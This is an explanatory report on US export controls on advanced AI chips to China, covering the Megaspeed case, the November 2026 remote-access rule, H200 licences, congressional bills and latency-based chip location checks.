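Investigators have had trouble telling renting from smuggling at Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company with about 50,000 chips unaccounted for. Sending the missing chips to China would have broken US law, but most lawyers at the time would have considered it legal for Megaspeed to keep them in Malaysia and run them for Chinese customers.

There is some evidence of the second. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor. That would explain some of the company's business, but not any missing chips.

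The US Commerce and Justice departments are conducting a criminal investigation into the alleged diversion. Singapore is looking into whether Megaspeed made false declarations when it bought servers, and whether servers it sent to Malaysia then went elsewhere. Megaspeed denies the allegations and says it takes its duties under US law very seriously.

Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. The US government put the company on its trade blacklist on 24 November 2026, together with six related companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. A blacklisting blocks new shipments but doesn't affect chips already installed. Malaysia's response could matter more, because chips can't run without a building and electricity, wherever their owner is registered. The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) reports that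 the Malaysian government told data-centre operators not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services.

### The rule that never took effect

The Biden administration had tried to deal with renting by limiting how many chips each country could have. Its AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, would have required a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world. It sorted countries into tiers, with few limits for close allies and a cap on the total computing power that most others could import. A cap on Malaysia's imports, for example, would also limit the computing power that Chinese customers could rent there, so it would matter less who used the chips.

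The rule also let small buyers purchase chips without a licence. According to National Law Review, each customer could have bought up to 26.9 million TPP a year this way, or about 1,700 H100s.

A cap on a country also restricts its own companies because of what foreign customers might do there. American chip companies objected to losing sales, and partner governments objected to their place in the tiers. In May 2025, days before the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) attributes the decision partly to these objections.

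No replacement came for eighteen months. The administration put similar conditions, including customer checks, into individual deals with foreign governments and companies, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). But a company in Singapore or Malaysia could generally still buy advanced chips without a licence and rent them to Chinese customers. Much of the capacity that the new rule addresses was built in those months.

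### What the November rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the replacement on 16 November 2026. It took effect three days later as an interim rule, with public comments open until January. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue it.

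Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes these five countries as having a higher-than-normal risk of diversion and lets the Commerce Department add others. Shipments to buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the exporter reports them every month.

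A separate control covers data centres everywhere outside the United States. An exporter needs a licence to supply one with advanced chips if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, certain foreign companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. American owners are not exempt, so Oracle could bring chips into Johor without a licence under the five-country rule and still need one under this control to serve ByteDance.

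The rule adds up chips across "linked data centers", so an operator can't stay under the limit by dividing a Chinese customer's chips among several of its own sites. Sites count as linked if a digital network lets them share resources and balance workloads "as a unified whole", according to the definition quoted in Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access* (2026).

The exporter has to find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't say, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of a forbidden use. This reverses the burden of proof, as BIS had already done for contract chipmakers. The rule also continues to apply to the chips after the sale, so an operator that buys them for local customers and later starts renting them to Chinese ones above the limit needs a licence for the change.

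A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that the control also applies when a customer from an unrestricted country acts as a middleman, training or supplying models for a Chinese company.

Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) points out that the rule doesn't specify what happens to a data centre that applied in time but has had no answer.

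Computing power used only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank products, posts or advertisements, is exempt once the supplier has filed details with BIS. The definition excludes anything that generates text, images, audio, video or software. The exemption could be worth a lot to social-media and shopping companies. It may also be the hardest part of the rule to police, because the same chips can rank videos one month and train a language model the next without any change to the customer list.

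### How large a model the limit allows

An H100 scores 15,824 TPP, so the limit works out at

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s.

At 40% of their peak speed, these chips would deliver in a year

758 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 3.154 × 10⁷ ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

That is almost exactly the EU's training threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A customer who could use 8-bit arithmetic throughout would get about twice as much. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP at 16 bits would take more than ten years.

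At the rental prices used earlier, 758 H100s cost between $16 million and $38 million a year. They draw about one megawatt. In its May 2025 guidance, BIS told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, so the new limit covers much smaller operations. For the newer B200, the limit is 333 chips, which leaves room for four of Nvidia's standard 72-chip racks.

The limit applies to each data centre or linked group, so a Chinese company could rent just under 12 million TPP from each of several unrelated providers. Eleven such rentals would together provide enough chips for a 10²⁶ FLOP run in a year. But training one model across eleven sites is much harder than training it in one building. Experiments and inference, by contrast, can run on separate clusters with little loss.

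It would be very difficult to do this for all the compute that China rents. ChinaTalk estimated in April that this was about a million H100-equivalents, which would require more than 1,350 separate providers or sites, each just under the limit. Malaysia has 117 approved data-centre projects. If all were independent and rented out the maximum, they would supply about 89,000 H100-equivalents, less than a tenth of the estimate. The rule could therefore slow China's largest developers considerably but do very little to stop a small Chinese company from training one model.

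### Which computing power stays outside

The rule as written does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have never left the country. ChinaTalk says a Chinese company renting chips in Virginia would not be affected, but expects the government to address this gap. The gap is large because the United States has most of the world's AI compute. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers, but never put the requirement into force.

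A provider would also be free of the rule if it had no chips under US jurisdiction, but very few chips fall outside that jurisdiction. It covers AMD's chips as well as Nvidia's, and BIS claims authority over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, even after they are built into a foreign server. In practice a provider would need Chinese chips, and Huawei has few to spare. This could change if Huawei's production grows, because a Malaysian data centre that used only Huawei's Ascend chips would have no American supplier that could ask about its customers.

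The rule also doesn't cover renters from the rest of the world. A start-up in Brazil or a government in Central Europe can rent 29,000 H100s without BIS asking who it is, unless it belongs to a Chinese company or works for one. This fits the aim of keeping China behind, but the rule does little for someone who wants few or no actors to have powerful models, because it neither limits nor records what these customers train.

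Some Chinese customers will try to hide that they are Chinese. The rule requires data centres to check for indirect ownership and control, so that a company can't escape it through a spin-off. But a data centre loses the rent if its own check finds Chinese ownership or control. The Super Micro and Taiwanese cases involved the same conflict of interest. Nobody can call back a server that has reached Shenzhen, but a provider that rents out chips still holds them and can cut off access the same day it discovers who a customer really is. The customer would keep any model it had already downloaded.

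### Objections from cloud companies and host countries

Cloud companies' lawyers question whether BIS has the authority to do this. Its powers come from a law on exporting goods, software and technology, and BIS said for years that selling computing capacity was none of these. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought Congress needed to extend its powers. BIS calls the rule a "logical extension" of controls that already apply to chips bought for Chinese companies. The rule formally regulates the export and transfer of chips, with renting as the reason for requiring a licence. BIS's argument is reasonable when a new shipment goes to a data centre with Chinese customers, but weaker when the chips have been in Johor for two years and only the customer changes.

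BIS also says that, since 2023, exports to a data centre have needed a licence if a Chinese company used more than half of the centre's computing power. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. If BIS is right, some of the largest leases in Southeast Asia involved illegal exports from the start. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claim and related ones in the rule "contestable", and it is hard to see how a cloud company could have known about the requirement, given BIS's earlier advice. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* reports that Nvidia had started using a similar threshold shortly before the rule came out, telling data-centre operators that 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies.

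Malaysia's difficulty is more practical. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, and some of those projects depend on Chinese demand. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply but asked Washington to clarify how the licences would work. He also said that Malaysia had received no evidence of tenants re-exporting chips and could not "simply accuse" them, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*.

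His ministry doesn't yet know who the data centres' Chinese customers are. Operators never had to disclose them, and most have signed confidentiality agreements, an analyst explains in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Many rent out only space, power and cooling, and may not know who uses the tenant's machines. The US puts the duty on whoever possesses the chips, which in such a building is the tenant. This solves most of the problem, because a company that owns thousands of chips must at least know who pays to use them. Malaysia is preparing a law that would make data centres report their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import, but the government doesn't expect to bring it to parliament until 2027, and the 90 days may run out before then.

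Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, has said that his country does not enforce US export controls but does not want companies to use Singapore to get around them. Washington wants more than that, and the rule threatens countries that "tolerate evasion" with import restrictions, tighter chip licensing or a lower standing in the US export system. These threats may get governments to cooperate, but Malaysia would still lack inspectors and customer records.

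The rule's effect will depend on how many licences BIS grants. BIS will decide case by case and has published no criteria for data centres. It expects about a hundred more applications a year, according to ChinaTalk. If it refuses most of them, Chinese developers will lose much of their best hardware, and ChinaTalk estimates that the US lead would grow by about six months. If it approves most of them, the rule will mainly give the government a better record than it has had of who rents chips to China.

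Any company or government outside the 22 countries can rent the chips for a 10²⁶ FLOP run if it has $170 million to $400 million, capable engineers and a provider with 29,000 chips available. A Chinese company can rent enough for about 10²⁵ FLOP a year from a single foreign provider for $16 million to $38 million. To get much more compute, it needs a provider with a US licence, a data centre in the United States that will accept it as a customer, or a false identity that passes the provider's checks.

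## The H200 licences and a government that chooses to sell

Chinese users get advanced chips through smuggling and renting in spite of US policy, but they can also get them under licences that the US government grants. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could ship its H200 chip to "approved customers in China" if the United States received a 25% cut of the sales. The US government chose to allow these sales while it controlled the supply as firmly as before, since China still had no chip as good and no factory that could make one.

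The Trump administration had already changed its mind once in 2025, about Nvidia's H20. Nvidia designed that chip to stay below the limits that the United States tightened in October 2023. The H20 has about 15% of an H100's rated speed but more memory, so it is better suited to running models than to training them. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, which stopped sales. In July the administration said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of the revenue. By then Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20 and were discouraging companies from buying it.

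The H200 was a much larger concession. It uses the same processor as the H100, with more memory, so it counts as one H100-equivalent. It is almost seven times as fast as the H20 on paper, and about twice as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950.

A January 2026 BIS rule set the terms for selling Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X to China. BIS used to presume that it would refuse licence applications for these chips, but it now considers each one separately, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. The Chinese buyer must have procedures for screening its own customers, and an independent US laboratory must test the chips, as Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) reports. Nvidia also asked to sell its newer Blackwell chips to China, but the administration did not approve the request.

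### Who received approval

On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released the licensing records. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies applied to send 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and BIS approved 879,868, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The committee named four of the buyers. Three got all the chips they requested, while Alibaba got 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 it requested, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*.

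The committee did not specify which chip model each buyer wanted. The last column below gives the number of chips divided by the 29,000 H200s needed for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run, assuming every chip is an H200.

| Buyer | Chips sought | Chips approved | Simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | 150,000 | 5 |
| Alibaba | 950,000 | 75,000 | 2.6 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 43,000 | 1.5 |
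| BYD | 4,000 | 4,000 | 0.1 |
| All others | 2.25 million | 608,000 | 21 |
| Total | 3.4 million | 880,000 | 30 |

The H200 shipments are large for China because, at 880,000 H100-equivalents, they equal Epoch AI's estimate of everything Huawei will make in 2026. The 3.4 million H100-equivalents that the companies asked for would have more than doubled the compute that ChinaTalk thought China had in April. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, called the shipments "a rounding error" compared with the size of the market, which is fair for Nvidia, since they are about 4% of the compute Epoch expects it to produce in 2026.

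The approvals could also have increased the number of actors able to do large training runs. BYD is a carmaker, but 4,000 H200s are more than enough for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts a New York Times investigation which found that the Commerce Department had cleared about two dozen Chinese companies as buyers or server assemblers. If twenty of them had shared the remaining 608,000 chips equally, each would have had just enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

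Critics of the licences focused on the buyers. All four named companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together they account for 31% of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called that "astonishing". The criticism is a little unfair to BIS, because Alibaba, Baidu and BYD were not on the list when it approved their licences. Tencent had been on it since January 2025. Yet BIS approved Tencent's full request and only 8% of Alibaba's, which is hard to explain as a judgement about military risk.

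Every application also listed the risk of diversion as "low", according to the committee. Some of Nvidia's applications named Maginfra and New Matrix, two firms that the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, called suspected "smuggling fronts". The New York Times reported that both had empty offices and ties to companies under sanctions. Neither firm answered CNBC's requests for comment, and Mast was unsure whether BIS had approved sales to them. A seller that rates the diversion risk of its own customers has the same conflict of interest as the sales staff in the smuggling cases. BIS did not approve everything, though. It turned down or left undecided requests for three-quarters of the chips.

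### Why so few chips arrived

A licence permits a sale but doesn't require one. On 11 May the records still listed the chips as "approved, not shipped". In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few.

Nvidia's accounts fit that description. In the quarter that ended in late July, H200 sales to China made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue, or under $1 billion. In the next quarter, which ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. Most of the deliveries therefore came after Kessler spoke.

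Nvidia has not published the number of chips. At an assumed $25,000 to $34,000 each, $2.4 billion would pay for 70,000 to 96,000 of them, and the previous quarter could add up to 38,000 more. China would then have received between 8% and 15% of the approved total, excluding any AMD chips, whose shipments are unknown. That would still be enough for two to four simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. The US government's 25% share of the $2.4 billion would be about $600 million.

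Part of the delay came from Washington, where Nvidia says the review and licensing process took more than half a year. But Patrick Moorhead, an industry analyst, told CNBC that sales were limited because the Chinese government had not authorised imports. According to Business Today, Beijing first allowed sales in the quarter that ended in July, months after Trump's announcement.

On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was "no longer shipping licensed Hopper data centre products to China" (Mathur, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*). Washington had already approved the chips, and Kress gave no reason for stopping the shipments. The decision cost Nvidia little, because China had provided only 2.2% of that quarter's data-centre revenue and total revenue had doubled in a year. In early December the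 company was still telling investors to expect nothing from China.

A licensed sale needs the consent of the US government, the Chinese government and the seller. Each blocked the trade at some point within a year.

### Whether selling keeps China on American chips

Jensen Huang argues that the United States should sell chips to China because AI developers write software for the chips they have. If Chinese developers have Nvidia's, their work stays tied to CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, and Huawei lacks the revenue and users it needs to improve. He says refusing to sell would make every Chinese company a Huawei customer. "Shielding Chinese chip makers from U.S. competition only strengthens them abroad", he said in remarks quoted by The Korea Times.

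Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a column by a former congressman, supports this with a precedent. In 1998 he voted to put American communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles, to keep the technology from China's military. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of US rules. The comparison is a useful warning, but those manufacturers could find the parts they needed elsewhere, while Huawei can't yet find enough high-bandwidth memory.

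China has plenty of engineers and electricity but is short of compute, so opponents of selling argue that each additional chip relieves the constraint that matters most. They also say that Huawei can sell everything it makes, so Nvidia would not take customers from it. Mast told a hearing in January that if Nvidia sold its chips freely to China, "the CCP would likely overtake us in the AI arms race". At an industry meeting reported by MeriTalk, he said he wanted American and allied companies to get the best chips first, without having to compete with Chinese buyers. In April he and Rick Crawford, who chairs the House Intelligence Committee (2026), said after a classified briefing that export controls had strengthened the American lead.

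Huawei's sales offer a test of these claims. Townhall reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, and attributes the growth to US restrictions. Hardly any H200s reached China in those months, so Huawei did grow in a market that Nvidia had mostly left. But memory supply limits how many chips Huawei can make, and the company has more orders than it can fill. If a customer had bought H200s instead, Huawei would have sold its chips to the next buyer. Nvidia would have to sell enough chips to clear Huawei's backlog before it reduced Huawei's sales, and Alibaba alone wanted more chips than BIS approved for all of China.

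More competition might still have forced Huawei to lower its prices, leaving it less money for research. That part of Huang's argument is plausible, but nobody can measure the effect from shipments.

While chips are this scarce, large developers take whatever they can get from both Nvidia and Huawei, and don't seem to treat the two as alternatives. Alibaba and Tencent placed large orders with Huawei and also sought H200s. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training but plans to use Huawei's Ascend chips for inference.

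Beijing's caution complicates both the case for selling and the case against it. If the Chinese government decides how many American chips enter the country, it can admit enough to fill the gaps and keep the rest of the market for Huawei. Washington can then make China only as dependent as Beijing allows. Opponents of selling have to explain why a government so short of compute would leave approved chips waiting for months. It may care more about self-sufficiency than its companies do. Another possible reason is that those companies could already rent Blackwell chips, which are better than the H200, in Southeast Asia. The US rule of November 2026 restricts such rentals, so the H200 may become more attractive to them.

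The opponents' best evidence is the amount of memory China would have received. Each H200 carries six stacks of HBM, so the approved chips, if all were H200s, would have contained about 5.3 million stacks. SemiAnalysis expected China's largest memory maker to produce about two million stacks in 2026. The United States has banned the sale of HBM to China since December 2024, but the licences would have let in millions of stacks, already mounted beside a better processor than Huawei's.

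The evidence so far suggests that sales on the approved scale would add much more to China's compute than they would take from Huawei, as opponents argue. Huang's claim is about what developers will depend on in five or ten years, and Nvidia has sold too few H200s in China to test it.

### Rare earths and the Affiliates Rule

China has a chokepoint of its own because it refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets for motors, weapons and precision machinery. It has used that position to get the United States to suspend an export control.

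That control is the Affiliates Rule, which BIS published at the end of September 2025. BIS keeps a blacklist, the Entity List, of foreign companies that need a licence to receive American goods. Before the rule, the restriction did not cover unlisted subsidiaries, even those wholly owned by a listed company. The rule extended it to any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed ones. The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains that ownership stakes are added together, so the rule would cover a company owned 30% by one listed company and 20% by another. Control without ownership, such as through board seats, would not be enough.

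The rule was in force for about six weeks. Under the trade truce reached in Busan, South Korea, the United States agreed to suspend it in exchange for China suspending its export restrictions on rare earths, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). The suspension was due to run from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026, after which the rule would return automatically, as Lowenstein Sandler's *One-Year Suspension Of End-User Controls For Affiliates Of Listed Entities* (2025) noted at the time.

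The affiliates rule did not return. In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to extend the truce to 10 January 2027, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security put the extension into effect on 9 November with its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), in which it gives no reason beyond the need to continue the suspension. On the same day China's commerce ministry extended its own suspension of export controls on 16 American organisations for two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

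The suspension matters more for the parts, tools and materials that a blacklisted chipmaker could order through an unlisted subsidiary than for finished AI chips, because BIS already requires a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China. BIS can list such subsidiaries one at a time, as it did with the six companies related to Megaspeed, but only after it has found them.

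China's leverage has limits. The United States restricted remote access to its chips on 16 November 2026, a week after BIS extended the suspension and three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. China also does not appear to have won the H200 decision in the trade talks, even though it came about a month after the Busan truce. If China had bargained for those chips, it would probably have let them in sooner.

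### What Congress may take out of the president's hands

Members of Congress who objected to the H200 decision sought the power to block such sales. Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act in December 2025. As introduced, it covered sales to US adversaries of any chip at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025). The Commerce Department would have to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving a licence, and Congress could block the licence with a joint resolution, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. The president could veto that resolution, so stopping a sale he wanted would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

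The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, according to Roll Call (2026). David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, opposed it. He endorsed an argument posted on X that the bill would weaken Trump's position against China, ArcaMax reports.

Supporters then turned to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July Senator Jim Banks got the act into the Senate's version, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The House passed its own version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports. That version had no comparable limits on chips. The Senate had not yet begun to debate its bill, because a vote to start debate had failed a week earlier.

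The year before, Nvidia and the White House had persuaded negotiators to drop a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, which would have let American buyers claim chips before any went to China. In November 2026, Huang resigned over reports that he had been close to a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied it. Lau and colleagues describe how his return added to bipartisan support for putting chip limits into the defence bill.

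On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the AI Overwatch Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act, which would require a way of checking where exported chips are. Eastland reported in Bloomberg on 4 December that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed. Negotiators had softened the MATCH Act to let companies service restricted chipmaking machines in China with US permission. At that point they had not released the final text, neither chamber had passed it, and the president would also have to sign it. If Congress doesn't finish before the new one meets in January, the bills will lapse and supporters will have to reintroduce them. But Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, and many of them want tighter limits.

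The AI Overwatch Act has changed since January. Eastland reports that it would now ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe the ban as permanent. The bill also has provisions against remote access. The administration already refuses to sell Blackwells to China, so the ban would change nothing at first, but it would prevent Trump or his successor from reversing that policy alone. The H200 is a generation older and falls below the limit Eastland describes. Unless the final text also keeps the 30-day review, the administration could go on licensing H200s as it did in 2026.

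Licensed sales are open only to Chinese companies that both governments accept, and in early December 2026 Nvidia was not selling to any of them. If sales resumed, a buyer would need about $1 billion for the 29,000 H200s in a 10²⁶ FLOP run, plus any part of the 25% payment that Nvidia passed on, and a site with 40 megawatts of power. A company like BYD could buy enough H200s for a 10²⁵ FLOP run for about $100 million. Both buyers could build openly, get Nvidia's technical support and keep the chips if the US government reversed its policy again.

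## The Chip Security Act and checks on where chips are

An export licence specifies where a chip may go, but it can't show where the chip is later. The Chip Security Act, one of the three bills that congressional negotiators agreed in December 2026 to put in the defence bill, would require exported AI chips to have some way of checking their location. The best-known way is to query the chip over the internet.

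### Measuring distance by delay

Recent AI chips each contain a unique secret cryptographic key. A chip can sign a message with this key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify which chip signed it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how to locate a chip this way. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge. The chip signs a reply, and the server measures how long the exchange took. If each challenge contains a new random number, nobody can prepare the reply in advance.

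Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If a reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal can have covered at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is no further away than

200 km/ms × 10 ms ÷ 2 = 1,000 km.

The true distance is usually shorter than the limit, because cables don't run straight, routers add delay and the chip takes time to sign. Each extra millisecond of delay adds 100 km to the limit. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes using several landmarks to narrow the area, and records of past delays to estimate where in it the chip is likely to be.

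Whether 1,000 km is precise enough depends on geography. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province to Singapore, is almost 2,000 km away, so a 10-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore shows that the chip is not in China. Even if part of the route were a radio link, where signals travel at about 300 km per millisecond, the limit would be at most 1,500 km. But southern Yunnan is a little over 800 km from Bangkok, so a chip that replies to a server in Bangkok in 10 milliseconds could still be in China.

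A valid reply proves that something holding the chip's key was within the calculated distance at that moment. An owner can delay the reply, but only to make the chip look further away. To make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Singapore, someone would need a copy of its key or control of the landmark. Avellar and Grunewald also warn that unusually fast private lines can make a chip look closer than it is. This is mainly a problem for methods that estimate distance from typical internet delays rather than from the speed of light, which no line can exceed.

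The reply doesn't show who is using the chip. A server in Johor that ByteDance rents would pass every location check.

### When a chip doesn't reply

A chip that doesn't reply may be switched off, broken, behind a firewall, in a warehouse or in China. An inspector can therefore learn almost nothing from one missing reply, but can learn much more when many chips from a large order don't reply. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips in which about 0.45% a year needed replacing. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips would replace about 45 a year. If 5,000 of them stopped replying in one month, breakdowns would not be a plausible explanation.

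The method can't track chips in transit or storage, because they have no power or network connection. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say the servers went on to China instead of into the buyer's data centre, so the landmark might never have received a first reply. The replicas that fooled the inspectors could not have signed a reply. A location check would therefore need a deadline for newly delivered chips to reply, with further deliveries paused if they missed it. Company-1 bought its servers over two years. If the deliveries were spread evenly, even a six-month deadline could have stopped about three-quarters of them.

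Avellar and Grunewald suggest another check, which nobody yet uses for export controls. An inspector would pick chips at random by serial number, and the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby US embassy or consulate. An owner missing half its chips would have less than a one in a thousand chance of meeting ten requests. If only 1% were missing, the inspector would need about 300 requests for a 95% chance of picking at least one missing chip. The method is much better at catching a front company than a data centre that sells a few chips on the side.

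Signals are cheap by comparison. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. At $12.5 million, that is about $2 for each AI chip that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, also found that signals were the cheapest of the bill's main options, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

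### What the bill would require

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Two months later, the White House's AI Action Plan called on the government to explore location checks, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports. The original bill specifically required location verification. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a more flexible version by 42 votes to 0, according to ZDNet Korea (2026). Bill Huizenga, who leads the bill in the House, offered an updated text in June as an amendment to the defence bill. The final version may differ, although Eastland reports that negotiators made few changes to the three bills.

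The June text, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, covers data-centre AI chips already under US export controls and computers that contain them. It excludes ordinary central processors and network switches. The Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that goes to a foreign country or changes hands within one. The mechanism would have to show reliably whether someone had diverted the chip to a country under a US arms embargo, or to any other country the department adds.

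The department could accept periodic inspections or inventories. It could also accept regular statements from an American company, or another company it considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for. An American company would have to keep continuous control over the chips' operation, repair and disposal. The department could also accept signals to a landmark, approve other methods, or set different requirements for different regions and companies. The bill could therefore become law without requiring any chip to report its location.

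In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that "periodic" inspections don't have to be surprise inspections. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound because a dishonest owner with enough notice can move equipment or prepare replicas.

After enactment, the department would have 210 days to recommend mechanisms, 270 days to propose a rule and a year to put it into force. If the president signed the bill in December 2026, the requirement would start by December 2027. The original bill allowed 180 days. The department would also have two years to assess stronger mechanisms, then up to two more to require them, so those might not take effect until the end of 2030.

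The June text weakened the duty to report diversion. Under the March version, the final rule had to require companies to tell BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, including after signs of tampering. In the June text, the rule only "may include" this duty. If the rule omits it, the act would not require a manufacturer to report that thousands of its chips had stopped responding. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters report from December, describes notification as a requirement, so the final text may be closer to the March version.

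The department could waive any part of the act if it found that the mechanisms unduly burdened American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security. It would also have to find that its other export powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips not covered by the requirement. These conditions are demanding, but the department itself would decide whether they were met, after consulting three other departments and giving Congress 30 days' notice.

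The act would not require a chip's owner to answer a location check until the chip left the United States. That leaves a gap for cases like that of Hao Global, the Texas company that pleaded guilty in Operation Gatekeeper, because a smuggler would not request a check when taking chips out of the country.

### Nvidia's software and the industry's objections

Nvidia already has software that does part of this. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips and can show which country they are in. The tool was voluntary until 30 November 2026, when Nvidia said it would require it for neoclouds (newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It combines data from the servers with communication delays (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires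 Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*).

TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips. That is about 1% of the AI chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. Nvidia also plans to inspect chips after delivery, but has not said what will happen to a customer that refuses to cooperate. The new requirement would apply to front companies that pose as cloud providers, but not to the small shell companies that buy from resellers.

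The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put it in writing (interview summarised in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm his account.

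Foster wants the bill to pass, and nobody else has confirmed the conversation. But Nvidia had announced a location tool three months before the association called the idea untested. The bill also lets companies comply through inspections, which are feasible. The association's objection would be stronger if it meant that no check had been tested against owners determined to defeat it, since Fleet Intelligence has so far run mainly on the chips of customers who chose to install it.

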